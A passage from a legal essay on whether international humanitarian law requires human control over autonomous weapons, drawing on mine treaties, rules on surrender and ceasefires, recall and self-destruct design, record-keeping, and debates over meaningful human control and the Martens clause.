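During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies laid mines that broke loose and kept sinking Chinese fishing boats and merchant ships after the war ended. In response, states adopted *Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907). According to its preamble, a ban was impossible at the time, so the treaty regulates what happens when control ends. A navy may lay an unanchored mine only if the mine becomes harmless within an hour after the person who laid it "ceases to control"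 it. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo must do so if it misses.

An anchored mine that stays in place may remain live for longer, but the navy must take every possible precaution for peaceful shipping and do its utmost to make the mine harmless within a limited time. If the navy is no longer watching the mines, it must notify shipowners and governments of the danger zones as soon as military needs permit. After the war, each state must tell its former enemy where it laid anchored mines off the enemy's coast.

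The Convention therefore lets a navy stop watching a weapon only if the weapon soon becomes harmless or the navy warns the people at risk.

The Convention has been weak as a treaty. It applies only if every state in the war is a party, and it allowed states without suitable mines to keep using their old ones until they could convert them. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article on the treaty's history, finds that it has not strictly applied in any war since 1907. The Convention also does not cover modern mines that react to a ship's noise or magnetic field instead of to contact. The article still concludes that the Convention has influenced customary law. The San Remo Manual, a restatement of naval law completed by a group of experts in 1994, repeats the one-hour limit.

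### Landmines

*Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II, applies the same idea on land in more detail. It belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which diplomats in Geneva now discuss autonomous weapons. The United Nations' *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996* lists 107 parties, including the United States, Israel, Türkiye, India and Pakistan, none of which joined Additional Protocol I.

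An army may keep hand-laid anti-personnel mines live indefinitely if it marks and fences the area, has military personnel monitor it to keep civilians out, and either clears the mines before abandoning the area or hands it to another state's forces that accept these duties. An army that does not want to guard a minefield must use mines that switch themselves off. No more than 10 per cent may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and a backup mechanism must ensure that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. Anti-personnel mines scattered by artillery or aircraft must always meet these limits.

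If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may still be live after 30 days, but no more than 10 after 120. If 10 per cent of the self-destruct mechanisms fail, the backup may fail in only 1 per cent of those mines (0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001). This calculation assumes that the two failures are independent. A backup that relied on the same damaged circuit would add little, so the Protocol specifies a simpler one, in which a component the mine needs, such as a battery, must run out permanently.

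The Protocol also distinguishes between losing control and giving it up. If enemy action forces an army out of a minefield, the army can stop guarding and clearing it until it retakes the area, but an army that leaves by choice must continue. There is much the same difference between a pilot whose link the enemy jams and a ministry that orders a drone without an antenna.

Most states decided that these rules still did not protect civilians well enough, and in 1997 they adopted a separate treaty on anti-personnel mines, the Ottawa Convention. Its parties may never use anti-personnel mines, even ones that are closely guarded or reliably expire. They must also clear existing minefields within ten years, unless the other parties grant an extension. But the ban covers only mines that a person sets off by touching them or coming close. It doesn't cover mines designed for vehicles, or a charge that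 a soldier watches and detonates by hand, even if the same charge would be banned when rigged for a passer-by to set off.

Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) reports that five states have recently left the Ottawa Convention, the most ever to leave a humanitarian disarmament treaty. The withdrawals of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took effect in December 2025. Finland's followed on 10 January 2026, according to Ukrinform's *Finland officially withdraws from Ottawa landmine treaty* (2026), and Poland's on 20 February. In its notice of withdrawal, reproduced in the United Nations' *Poland* (2025), the Polish government argued that enemies could exploit "the military asymmetry created by our legal and moral restraint". Ukraine could not withdraw during a war, so it announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty instead. The other parties replied that the treaty does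 not allow suspension.

All five states have given up a ban on mines but remain parties to Amended Protocol II, whose older rule requires them either to guard their mines or to make sure that the mines expire. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links the new use and production of anti-personnel mines to at least 6,929 deaths and injuries in 2025, the highest annual total since 2020.

### A mine waits, but a drone searches

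The ICRC, which counts mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, notes that several rules in Amended Protocol II apply when soldiers lay a mine, not when it explodes. This supports its view that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins at activation.

The mine treaties do not apply to autonomous weapons in general and offer only an analogy for most drones, though some drones may fall under them. Amended Protocol II defines a mine as a munition placed on, under or near a surface and set off by a person or vehicle. A drone that circles overhead does not fit this definition, but one that lands beside a road and explodes when a truck passes arguably does, since the ability to fly into position should not exempt a mine from the Protocol.

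The analogy between mines and drones is weakest where movement matters. A military can fence a minefield to keep civilians out, but it cannot fence off the air above a district. A one-hour time limit also restricts a drone much less than a loose mine, unless the drone has a limit on where it may go. In an hour, a mine in a two-knot current drifts about 3.7 kilometres, while a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 100 kilometres, an area more than 700 times as large.

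In other ways a mine is more dangerous than a drone. It cannot tell a soldier's foot from a child's, whereas a drone may at least recognise a truck. A mine can also stay live for decades, while a small drone may run out of power in less than an hour. Global Issues' *UN urges adherence to mine ban treaty* (2026) reports that at least 58 states and territories are still contaminated with mines.

People who favour autonomous weapons can point out that states have long allowed militaries to leave weapons unwatched. When states wanted soldiers to monitor a minefield, they wrote that into a treaty, which would have been unnecessary if general law already required it. This is a fair reading of existing law, although the permission has always come with conditions. The ICRC puts more weight on what followed, when most states found that precautions and time limits on landmines did not protect people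 adequately and banned the mines that people set off. It wants a similar ban on autonomous weapons that target people, before armies come to depend on them.

### Surrender and people out of combat

A military may have to stop a weapon even if it is due to expire in an hour, for example because an enemy soldier surrenders before then. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of combat. This covers people in the enemy's power, people who clearly express an intention to surrender, and people who cannot defend themselves because of wounds or sickness. They lose the protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. DCAF, a Geneva centre for the governance of armed forces, notes that the Rome Statute makes it a war crime to kill or wound a combatant who has surrendered. The protection starts before capture and, according to a commentary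 by the lawyer Michael Cottier quoted by the Case Matrix Network, exists precisely to cover that period.

A soldier can surrender to a machine if someone is watching through it. In 1991 Iraqi troops on the island of Faylaka waved white cloths at a small reconnaissance drone from the battleship USS Wisconsin, because they knew that shelling usually followed it. The drone's operators saw the cloths on their screen and asked the captain what to do.

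Without an operator, the weapon would have to interpret signs of surrender itself. The ICRC lists raised hands, discarded weapons and a white flag, but adds that soldiers may surrender in "any other suitable fashion". France and Belgium treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to negotiate. A sensor may not distinguish a soldier bending to lay down a rifle from one about to shoulder it. The weapon would also have to keep observing a soldier who had surrendered, in case they picked the rifle up again.

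A designer could make the drone break off its attack whenever it sees raised hands or a dropped weapon. The drone would then spare some people who had not surrendered. That is lawful, but it gives the enemy an easy way to defeat the drone, because some fighters would feign surrender even though doing so is unlawful. Breaking off in this way does not require contact with a human, but it does not help an unconscious soldier, who makes no gesture. Restricting the drones to attacking vehicles reduces the problem without removing it, because a crew may try to surrender from inside a vehicle and the drone may be recognizing only the hull.

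A person must still be reachable after a drone spares a soldier. Otherwise, another drone may kill the same soldier minutes later because nobody has told it not to. Someone must also take the soldier prisoner. If conditions prevent an army from evacuating the soldiers it captures, Article 41(3) requires it to release them and take feasible precautions for their safety. It may not kill them on the grounds that nobody is nearby to lead them away.

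An army's duty to accept a surrender depends on whether it could reasonably recognise the offer. An army that left nobody to receive an offer might therefore argue that it never received one, but Article 40 limits that argument. It forbids commanders to deny quarter, which means to order that there be no survivors, to threaten the enemy with this, or to fight on that basis. The ICRC argues that an army may breach this rule by using anti-personnel autonomous weapons that cannot recognise surrender or incapacity, particularly in swarms. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) repeats the warning.

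If nobody is observing the drones and nobody can recall them, no one in the area can effectively surrender until the drones leave. A shell cannot accept a surrender either, and nobody thinks that shelling amounts to denial of quarter, but gunners can cease fire when an observer reports white flags. A single misread gesture by a drone would not prove denial of quarter, but the case would be much stronger against a commander who sent a hundred drones to hunt infantry, knowing that they would strike people whether or not those people had given up.

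### Ceasefires

The ICRC distinguishes surrender from capitulation, which the two sides negotiate. A garrison may agree by radio to lay down its arms at noon, and two governments may agree to a ceasefire along the whole front. In both cases the duty to stop comes from the agreement. A later strike on an enemy tank may comply with every targeting rule and still break the ceasefire. Under the Hague Regulations of 1907, a serious violation of an armistice allows the other side to denounce it and, in urgent cases, to resume fighting immediately, so an attack by one forgotten group of drones could restart a war.

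A drone's sensors cannot detect a ceasefire, because a tank looks the same before and after its government signs one. If the parties have agreed in advance when a truce will start, the commander can program the drones to stop at that time. Otherwise, a human must be able to send them an order to stop, or they must stop flying before the ceasefire starts.

Negotiators have long dealt with this problem, usually by leaving time for the news to travel. Delegates signed the armistice of 11 November 1918 shortly after five in the morning, and it took effect at eleven. Suppose a force launches drones at a steady rate around the clock, each flies for nine hours (the maximum for one version of the Harpy), and nobody can recall them. If the force stops launching when a ceasefire is signed, a third of the drones then in the air will still be searching for targets six hours later. To prevent this, the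 notice period must be at least as long as the longest remaining flight, and the force has to know that length before its government sets the time for a ceasefire.

Even with a working radio link, a weapon needs a way to verify that an order to stop is genuine. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese officer, fought on in the Philippines until 1974 because he thought leaflets announcing the end of the war were an enemy trick. He stopped when his former commander came in person to relieve him. The enemy could easily disarm a drone that accepted any stop signal, so the recall order needs a code that the enemy cannot forge. The people who hold the code must also survive the war or pass it on to someone who does.

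### Searching for the wounded

Many local truces exist so that both sides can collect the wounded. The First Geneva Convention, which every state has joined, requires the parties to a conflict to take all possible measures without delay to search for and collect the wounded and sick, "particularly after an engagement". The Second Convention sets a similar duty for the wounded and shipwrecked at sea. These duties protect enemy soldiers as well as a force's own.

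Soldiers who fight at close range know that an engagement has happened and roughly where the wounded are. After an autonomous strike, a force may know neither. If the drones on the road destroy a truck and the driver crawls into a ditch, the commander with the closed screen cannot consider a search until the system reports when and where it struck. A drone could also look for survivors with a thermal camera, although a person would still have to judge from the picture whether someone needed help.

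The duty extends only to what is possible. An army need not send medics 20 kilometres behind enemy lines, just as a submarine need not surface among hostile warships. But the army may still be able to pass on the casualties' location, or agree to a pause so that the other side can collect its own. A force that could easily have learned where its drones had struck, but chose not to, will find it hard to show that it took all possible measures.

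The force must also avoid attacking the rescuers. An ambulance driving to a burning truck uses the same road and may well have the same chassis as the vehicles in the target profile. Medical vehicles have special protection, but a drone that matches only the outline of a truck may miss the red cross on the side. Before anyone goes to help, someone has to stop the drones or know that they have expired. A human must therefore be reachable even if the original strike was lawful and the drone carried it out correctly.

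### Recall and self-destruction

Engineers can end an autonomous operation in several ways. The definitions of the three automatic methods below follow Amended Protocol II.

| Method | How it ends the operation | Needs a link | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | A person orders the weapon to return or stop | Yes | A weapon the force can use again |
| Self-destruction | An automatic mechanism destroys the munition | No | Fragments, and danger to anyone nearby |
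| Self-neutralisation | An automatic mechanism makes the munition inoperable | No | A munition that still contains explosive |
| Self-deactivation | An essential component, such as a battery, runs out for good | No | A munition that still contains explosive |

The ICRC holds that if users cannot deactivate a weapon in time, it must be able to destroy or neutralise itself, and must have a backup that deactivates it. The weapon must stop functioning as an autonomous weapon once it no longer serves the military purpose for which it was launched. The ICRC took this wording almost unchanged from the Protocol's rule on anti-vehicle mines that armies scatter from a distance. But the Protocol requires these features only "to the extent feasible", and the ICRC drops that qualification. Diplomats in the UN talks have been negotiating their own deactivation clause.

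A mechanism cannot determine whether a strike still serves a military purpose, so engineers would have to use a timer or a boundary. A six-hour timer leaves the weapon active for six hours, even if the purpose disappeared after one. Self-destruction therefore limits the damage from a lost link, but it doesn't replace a recall order when the reason to stop is a surrender or a ceasefire.

Designers also have to decide what a drone does when its link fails. An enemy with a jammer can defeat the whole group if every drone breaks off immediately. But if the drones carry on until they run out of power, jamming removes the last means of stopping an attack that has gone wrong. A possible compromise, based on the 1907 rule on drifting mines, is to let a drone continue for a short time after control ends and then require it to become harmless. For a fast drone in a populated district, that time might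 be a few minutes. Someone has to set the limit before launch, and it should depend on how quickly conditions in the area change.

The failure limits for landmines are a poor guide to what is acceptable in a drone, because a drone whose boundary setting fails may fly into the next town, while a mine that fails to switch off stays where it is. However, a drone can't stay in the air after its battery runs out, so it is more likely to end up as wreckage with a live warhead than to keep searching for targets. Such wreckage falls under another CCW protocol, on explosive remnants of war. Under the text in the UK government's *Protocol V* (2023), each party is responsible for the remnants in territory under its control. A force that left remnants in territory it does not control must, where feasible, provide technical, financial or other help after active hostilities end.

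### Records and investigations

A force can't deal with the mines it is responsible for if nobody knows where they are, and the soldiers who laid them may be dead or far away when somebody needs to find them. Mine law therefore requires armies to keep records. Under Amended Protocol II, a force must record the boundaries of each minefield in relation to at least two reference points, along with the number and type of mines, the kind of fuse, how long they stay active, and when it laid them. Commanders must store copies high enough in the chain of command to keep them safe. After active hostilities, the force must share the information with the other side and the UN, with some exceptions for security.

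Records also matter for investigations. The Geneva Conventions oblige states to search for people suspected of grave breaches and bring them to court, and customary law requires states to investigate war crimes that their own forces may have committed. Under Additional Protocol I, commanders who become aware of a breach must begin disciplinary or criminal proceedings where appropriate. A military has to learn enough about a civilian death to know whether it needs to investigate, though no general rule requires a full criminal investigation of every such death.

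Without someone watching a strike to raise the alarm, a military may first hear that something went wrong days later, from a hospital, a journalist or the other side. Suppose villagers report that a drone hit a bus at ten past two. The army and the enemy may both have had several groups of drones in the area. If the army has no record of where its own drones were, it can neither confirm the report nor honestly deny it.

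If a military stopped watching and controlling its operations, investigators could lose evidence of what commanders were told before a strike. In September 2009 a German colonel in Kunduz, Afghanistan, ordered American aircraft to bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had seized. The strike killed civilians who had gathered around the tankers. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights held, in *Hanan v. Germany*, that Germany had investigated adequately. Prosecutors had thermal images from the aircraft and recordings of the radio traffic between the command post and the pilots, so they could compare what the colonel claimed to have believed with what people had told him at the time. If autonomous drones had found the tankers by themselves, there would have been no radio conversation to record.

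Investigators of an autonomous operation would need to know who activated the weapon and what that person knew about the area. They would also need the software version, the target profile, the confidence threshold, and the limits on time and place. All of this exists before launch, so the force can keep it at headquarters even if the drone carries no transmitter. The sensor data from the last few seconds is harder to preserve because the drone usually destroys it along with the target. A drone with a link could send one image before impact, or a second drone could film the strike. If neither is possible, someone can visit or photograph the site afterwards. The UN draft would require how such weapons function to be traceable, and the ICRC considers that provision essential.

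A log that contains only the machine's conclusions is of little use as evidence. The drones on the road reported four trucks destroyed because they had classified four objects as trucks and struck them. If one was a bus, it would still appear in the log as a truck, and an investigator could not find the error from the log alone. The investigator also needs the picture the drone used to classify the object, and enough other information to check whether that picture was accurate.

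## Whether existing law requires human control in general

Suppose the drones on the road work as intended and destroy four trucks full of soldiers, with nobody else nearby. The commander took every precaution that Article 57 requires before launch, and nothing happened afterwards that a person would have stopped. The attack would be unlawful only if a further rule required a human to control each use of force, however well the machine performs. No IHL treaty states such a rule. Lawyers who believe in one have to derive it from other sources, such as the fact that the law addresses people, the century-old Martens clause on humanity and public conscience, or human rights.

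### The phrase "meaningful human control"

The idea became prominent through Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit the group with a series of papers, starting in 2013, arguing that international law should require "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. Several governments were immediately interested, which they had not been when campaigners called for a ban. *Filling the Empty Box*, a commentary published by the European Society of International Law, attributes this to the phrase being easy to understand and vague enough for states that disagree to accept. States can also use it without deciding where automation ends and autonomy begins.

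Vagueness is less useful in a legal rule. In a 2016 briefing paper for the Geneva talks, Roff and Moyes listed questions that the phrase leaves open, including whether the control concerns the weapon itself or the wider situation in which a military uses it, and how much of it engineers can program in advance. They also asked how far current practice should set the standard, since militaries already use weapons over which people have limited control. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) choose a narrow definition, under which a person must be able to intervene in the targeting decision at some point during the engagement. On a broad definition, designing the weapon or deciding to deploy it would be enough, so the commander on the road would have controlled the drones simply by launching them.

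### The people the law addresses

The ICRC starts from the undisputed premise that IHL can work only through people, because states and armed groups are abstract entities. Some IHL rules refer explicitly to these people, for example as "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC concludes that humans must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this to a machine.

"Cannot delegate" may mean that commanders remain responsible for a task they hand over, or that they may not hand it over at all. The premise supports only the first meaning. In common-law countries, a hospital can have a "non-delegable" duty of care towards its patients. It may still hire an outside contractor to treat them, but it is liable if the contractor is careless. Similarly, if the law binds humans, a human must answer for every attack, but the claim that a human must also decide on each one needs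 a further premise.

Other writers accept the same premise but reach a different conclusion. *Autonomous Weapons*, a law-journal article, agrees that IHL's duties bind humans and that machines cannot take them over, yet argues that existing law can regulate these weapons. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Nathan Wood, an ethicist of war, writes that IHL "imposes obligations on belligerents, not their equipment". He argues that a drone cannot attack anyone in the legal sense because it does not act. It executes a process, much as a shell follows its trajectory, so the attack is the act of the person who launched it. This answers the claim that a machine has taken over a human decision, but it makes human control trivially easy to achieve, because the same argument would apply to a weapon that someone activated for a year across a whole continent.

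Peter Asaro, a philosopher quoted by Shany and Shereshevsky, argues that human judgement is part of what makes a system just, so "Justice itself cannot be delegated to automated processes." This is persuasive for a criminal trial, where the accused can answer the charge and the court must give reasons, but less so for combat, where an enemy soldier has no right to a hearing and a gunner gives no reasons for firing. The legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, quoted by Jensen, considers the law's focus on humans merely a product of its history and would explore alternatives.

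A more modest argument starts from the wording of particular rules. Proportionality depends on the harm that "may be expected", and a machine that calculates a probability does not expect anything in the legal sense, so a person must form an expectation about the attack. But the rule does not require that person to do so at the last moment, or about a specific target, such as one truck.

McFarland, in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, derives a requirement from this narrower basis. IHL does not fix any type or degree of human intervention, but the people responsible for an attack must be able to intervene as much as their own duties require. They need enough information about the attack, the weapon and its surroundings, and enough ability to change what the weapon does when circumstances change. McFarland treats this as risk management. The responsible person no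 longer aims the weapon, but must watch for developments that make a violation unacceptably likely, including a "runaway failure" that nobody can stop.

Elliot Winter's article in JURIST presents McFarland as one of the more permissive writers, because McFarland finds no rule that necessarily excludes "a degree of reliance on machines". McFarland's requirement can still be strict. A crew whose gun fires only at missiles over open sea may have little to watch for, but a commander whose drones are hunting trucks among buses has much more. Existing law supports this version of the argument best, but this version makes human control a means of obeying other rules. If the commander could obey those rules without watching, McFarland's requirement would not make the strike on the four trucks unlawful.

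### The Martens clause

In 1899, states at the Hague Peace Conference could not agree on how to treat civilians who take up arms against an occupying army. Fyodor Martens, a lawyer in the Russian delegation, proposed a clause to cover whatever the treaty left out. Under the version in Additional Protocol I, people whom no treaty provision protects are still protected by principles of international law derived from custom, humanity and "the dictates of public conscience". According to the International Court of Justice, the clause is customary law, so it also applies to states outside the Protocol.

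The argument from the Martens Clause is that no treaty settles whether a machine may decide to kill, so the principles of humanity and public conscience apply, and both forbid killing without human control. Human Rights Watch wants governments to apply the clause when they review new weapons.

Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, who taught law at the US Naval War College when they wrote *Out of the Loop*, argue that treaties leave no gap for the Martens Clause to fill. The clause applies only where treaties don't cover an issue, and states have adopted detailed rules on weapons and attacks since it was written. Schmitt and Thurnher consider it exceptionally unlikely that a weapon could comply with all of those rules and be unlawful because of the clause alone. Their opponents can reply that the rules determine whom an attacker may strike and how much harm is acceptable, but not who or what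 must decide.

Even if the treaties do not mention human control, that omission does not prohibit operating without it. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that no rule makes a weapon's legality depend on specific authorisation. It also called the Martens Clause an effective way to deal with the "rapid evolution of military technology", but did not find that the clause banned nuclear weapons outright.

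For the clause to create a ban, someone would have to establish what the public conscience dictates. Opinion polls could measure this, but people may answer differently if told that the drone would save their own soldiers or make fewer mistakes than a pilot. Statements by governments are better evidence. Yet if enough governments agreed that humanity forbids such weapons, they could adopt a treaty or develop a customary rule, and would hardly need the clause. Governments banned blinding lasers by treaty in 1995, before armies had used them widely.

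Lawyers have tried to derive new duties from general principles before. In its 2009 guidance on civilians who take part in fighting, the ICRC concluded from the principles of humanity and military necessity that soldiers must use the least harmful means even against people they may lawfully attack. Shany and Shereshevsky note that important states and commentators largely rejected this. They also warn that if humanitarian lawyers derive duties from the principle of humanity, military lawyers may derive permissions from the principle of necessity, for instance to bomb a militant group's financial assets or to refuse relief supplies. For this reason they would prefer states to write a new rule on human control.

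The clause does prevent a government from arguing that people have no legal protection from autonomous weapons just because no treaty mentions those weapons. But it bans them only if there is an independent reason to think that killing without human control is inhumane. Most people who offer such a reason appeal to human dignity.

### Dignity and the freedom not to shoot

Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, argued that a person attacked by an autonomous weapon is "reduced to being an object that has to be destroyed", without even a futile chance to appeal to the enemy's humanity. Others emphasise that machines cannot feel compassion.

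Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, finds that nearly every critique relies on the idea that these weapons are unacceptable because they are not human, and challenges that idea. Anyone who cites soldiers who spare an enemy out of compassion must also consider soldiers who feel none and deliberately kill a civilian. It is also unclear why dignity should depend on whether a human carries out the final step of an attack. If programmers and a commander have arranged for a drone to attack only lawful targets, people have made a decision about those targets, though earlier and in general terms.

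Shany and Shereshevsky make a version of the argument that applies even if machines obey IHL better than people do. The law of war permits soldiers to kill lawful targets but does not oblige them to. During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell chose not to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along the top of a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. He held fire partly because the man seemed a fellow creature rather than a "Fascist". No rule protected the man, and a drone that matched him to its target profile would have killed him. Shany and Shereshevsky value the choice itself, whatever the motive, because it lets people on both sides believe that the outcome is not fixed. They also fear that autonomous weapons would use all the force the law permits, all the time and against every lawful target, where soldiers use it selectively.

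This argument concerns the loss of a chance to spare someone, which error rates don't measure, but much of ordinary warfare already lacks that chance. A gunner who shells a trench can refuse to fire, but cannot spare one man in it who is holding up his trousers. If the lack of that choice makes an autonomous weapon unlawful, it is hard to explain why artillery is lawful. Commanders can also show some mercy in advance, for example by programming the drones not to attack retreating soldiers. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that machines able to hold back would weaken their argument, though they see few signs that states plan to build them. They also accept that other considerations could outweigh their argument if the machines greatly reduced suffering.

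The argument also covers only attacks on people. It gives no reason to object when a gun shoots down a missile or a drone destroys an unattended radar. At most, it supports a rule about weapons that kill people, not about every use of force.

### The right to life

Supporters of the dignity argument look to human-rights law for a legal basis. Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids states to deprive anyone of life arbitrarily. In General Comment 36, the Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, wrote that autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult questions about this right. It concluded that states should not develop them and put them into operation unless it has been established that their use complies with Article 6 and other international law.

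The comment is not binding and does not prescribe the assessment's outcome. Shereshevsky and Shany, who was on the Committee when it adopted the text, acknowledge that it identified difficult questions without giving definitive answers.

Anyone making a human-rights argument must also account for IHL, which applies to the same killing. According to the International Court of Justice, the more specific law takes priority if the two conflict, and during hostilities that is usually IHL. A soldier who kills an enemy lawfully under IHL has not normally taken life arbitrarily. Shany and Shereshevsky answer that the two bodies of law do not conflict here, because IHL neither requires nor rejects human control. They compare human control with privacy and data protection. IHL barely covers either, so scholars apply human-rights law to them even in wartime.

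The comparison is ingenious, but privacy is a marginal subject in IHL, whereas killing in combat is its main one. Shany and Shereshevsky admit that human-rights law has almost never governed targeting decisions and that states may not accept their argument. They also concede that, without a specific agreement, it is hard to claim that existing law prohibits autonomous weapons. This concession is especially credible because they want the law to require human control. Their argument is stronger for policing, including by soldiers in occupied territory, because human-rights law applies more fully there and generally allows officers to kill only to protect life.

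### The permissive case

Schmitt and Thurnher were replying to Human Rights Watch's 2012 call for a ban. They accept that IHL requires subjective judgements, such as how much a military advantage is worth, and that machines would be unlikely to make them for the foreseeable future. They argue that machines do not need to, because people make the judgements earlier. Programmers turn them into numerical limits, such as the amount of civilian harm at which the weapon must break off. The commander then decides whether a weapon with those limits is suitable for a particular place. The legal test is whether that decision was reasonable, given the weapon's accuracy, the doubt about targets and how quickly the surroundings may change. They therefore consider it somewhat misleading to describe the human as "out of the loop".

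This position still limits unsupervised operations. Schmitt and Thurnher write that the longer it has been since a person last programmed the weapon, the less reasonable the decision to use it generally becomes. Settings based on how people in a town usually move around, for example, may be out of date by the time of the strike. A permissive lawyer could therefore condemn a three-day patrol over a town as readily as a cautious one would. But the permissive lawyer would object to the launch as unreasonable, and would not treat the lack of a human at the moment of the strike as a separate breach.

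Permissive writers also expect machines to comply with the law better than people in some circumstances. A machine does not fear for its life, so it can wait to fire until someone shoots at it. Schmitt and Thurnher add that a ban on autonomous weapons could harm civilians, because an attacker who could not use a precise autonomous weapon could lawfully use a less precise weapon under human control.

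Wood illustrates the point with an imaginary enemy command centre in a city, where five to ten civilians usually work. Wood supposes that the target is important enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons would kill the soldiers but also shoot three to five civilians, such as cleaners whose mops it mistakes for rifles. Wood concludes that the attacker would have to use the drone, because the law requires attackers to choose the means that minimises civilian harm.

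The conclusion depends on which alternatives Wood compares. The drone is better than the bomb, but if the drone could send its picture to an operator who would recognise a mop, the same duty would favour using the drone with the operator. The example shows that an autonomous weapon can be better than a cruder one, but not that human control is unnecessary. It also assumes that the building itself is a lawful target, which a bus on the road is not.

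In 2013, Schmitt and Thurnher called a ban on autonomous weapons premature because none had gone beyond the design stage. That part of their argument no longer holds, because armies have since fought with drones that reportedly select their own targets.

### What would prove a customary rule

A general duty of human control could also exist as customary law. States would have to follow a general practice of human control, and do so because they believe the law requires it (*opinio juris*) rather than out of habit or convenience. The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, according to conclusions that the International Law Commission adopted in 2018.

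Military practice offers some support for a general requirement of human control. Human operators supervise almost all existing autonomous weapons in real time, apart from weapons such as mines. But militaries have reasons besides the law to do this, such as the need to protect their own aircraft and distrust of the software. The US directive on autonomous weapons, reproduced in the ICRC's *United States, Use of Autonomous Weapons*, requires a weapon to stop or ask for an operator's input if it cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area. But the directive is a policy, which may be stricter than the government thinks the law requires. Use of the Harpy, and of the unconnected drones over Ukraine, counts against a general requirement, because their users have accepted that nobody will supervise the strike.

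States' public statements are evidence of what they believe the law is. In 2019 the expert group in Geneva agreed that human judgement is "essential in order to ensure" that the use of autonomous weapons complies with international law. In 2022, 70 states stressed the need for appropriate human control, judgement and involvement to ensure compliance with IHL. Both statements treat human involvement as a way to comply with other rules, so they support a requirement like McFarland's but not a separate rule that the commander would break by destroying four military trucks without watching.

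Some governments have taken a more permissive view. The United States has long maintained that the law of war does not prohibit autonomous weapons as such (Cherry 2021) and that they may reduce harm to civilians. The United Kingdom describes human control as the combined effect of safeguards throughout a weapon's life, not just when targets are selected. Jensen concludes that states' views vary too widely to establish a prohibition.

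Better evidence would be a military manual that described human control as a legal obligation, or a government that refused to buy a weapon because using it without such control would be unlawful. Protests against the strike in Zaporizhzhia would also count if governments condemned Russia for letting a drone choose a target, even a military one, because they would then be supporting a new rule. Governments that objected only to the civilian deaths would be applying rules that everyone already accepts.

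The accused state's reply would matter too. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice reasoned that a state confirms a rule when it defends its conduct by invoking an exception to it. Likewise, the case for a duty of human control would be stronger if the accused state insisted that a human had been in control, and weaker if it replied that no human was needed. Even if a customary rule emerged, it would not bind a state that had objected persistently while the rule was forming.

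### The ICRC's middle position

The ICRC does not argue that existing law requires a person to approve or watch every strike. Its proposals for a new treaty include effective supervision and timely intervention, but it reads current law as allowing the amount of control to vary with the context. Under that reading, the users of a weapon must still be able to foresee its effects and limit them as IHL requires.

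The ICRC bases this minimum partly on the customary ban on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. It considers using a weapon "tantamount to blind firing" if the user cannot understand, predict or explain what the weapon will do. The ICRC thinks the ban would probably cover complex swarms whose behaviour emerges from how the drones interact, because a commander could hardly anticipate the effects.

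Foreseeability is also why the ICRC prefers targets that are military by nature, since their legal status is likely to stay the same between activation and the strike. A weapon's behaviour is harder to predict in war than in peacetime tests because the enemy will try to hack it, feed it false signals or disguise targets. The ICRC's approach therefore requires more control as the weapon or the place becomes less predictable. A ship's gun may need few limits beyond a fixed sector of sky and a type of missile to engage, whereas drones over a town need much narrower limits and may need someone who can stop them.

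Wood objects that predictability is a matter of degree, so commanders should ask whether a weapon is predictable enough for a particular mission. The ICRC allows for this to some extent, since its proposed treaty would ban weapons whose effects people cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain. The requirement that people be able to explain the effects is more controversial. A commander may know from tests that drones mistake 1 per cent of trucks for launchers, but not know why. That error rate is a good basis for prediction while conditions resemble the tests, but an explanation becomes valuable when conditions change. If engineers know that the drones recognise launchers by their long tubes, the commander can foresee more mistakes on a road where trucks carry pipes.

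The ICRC wants commanders to ensure that every possible strike complies with IHL, while Schmitt and Thurnher ask only that the decision to launch be reasonable. The two standards are closer in practice than they sound, because the ICRC expects commanders to account only for reasonably foreseeable changes. Under either standard, a commander could launch a short attack on warships in an empty stretch of sea but could not send drones for six hours into a town whose traffic nobody has studied. The standards are more likely to differ when a commander knows that the drones will probably hit a few civilian vehicles but considers the missile launchers they are targeting important enough to accept that risk. The ICRC's standard appears to rule out this attack, because the commander could not ensure that every possible strike would be lawful. A lawyer who takes the more permissive view would first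 ask how many vehicles might be hit, how important the launchers are, and whether the commander had a better weapon.

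## Whether human supervision works in practice

Human control protects civilians only if the supervisor can notice a mistake and stop the attack in time. Militaries have had people approve or supervise attacks for decades, and some of their worst mistakes happened while a person had the power to prevent them.

### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both civilian and military aircraft. About seven minutes later, the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system could track aircraft by radar and guide missiles to them, but the captain made the decision to fire.

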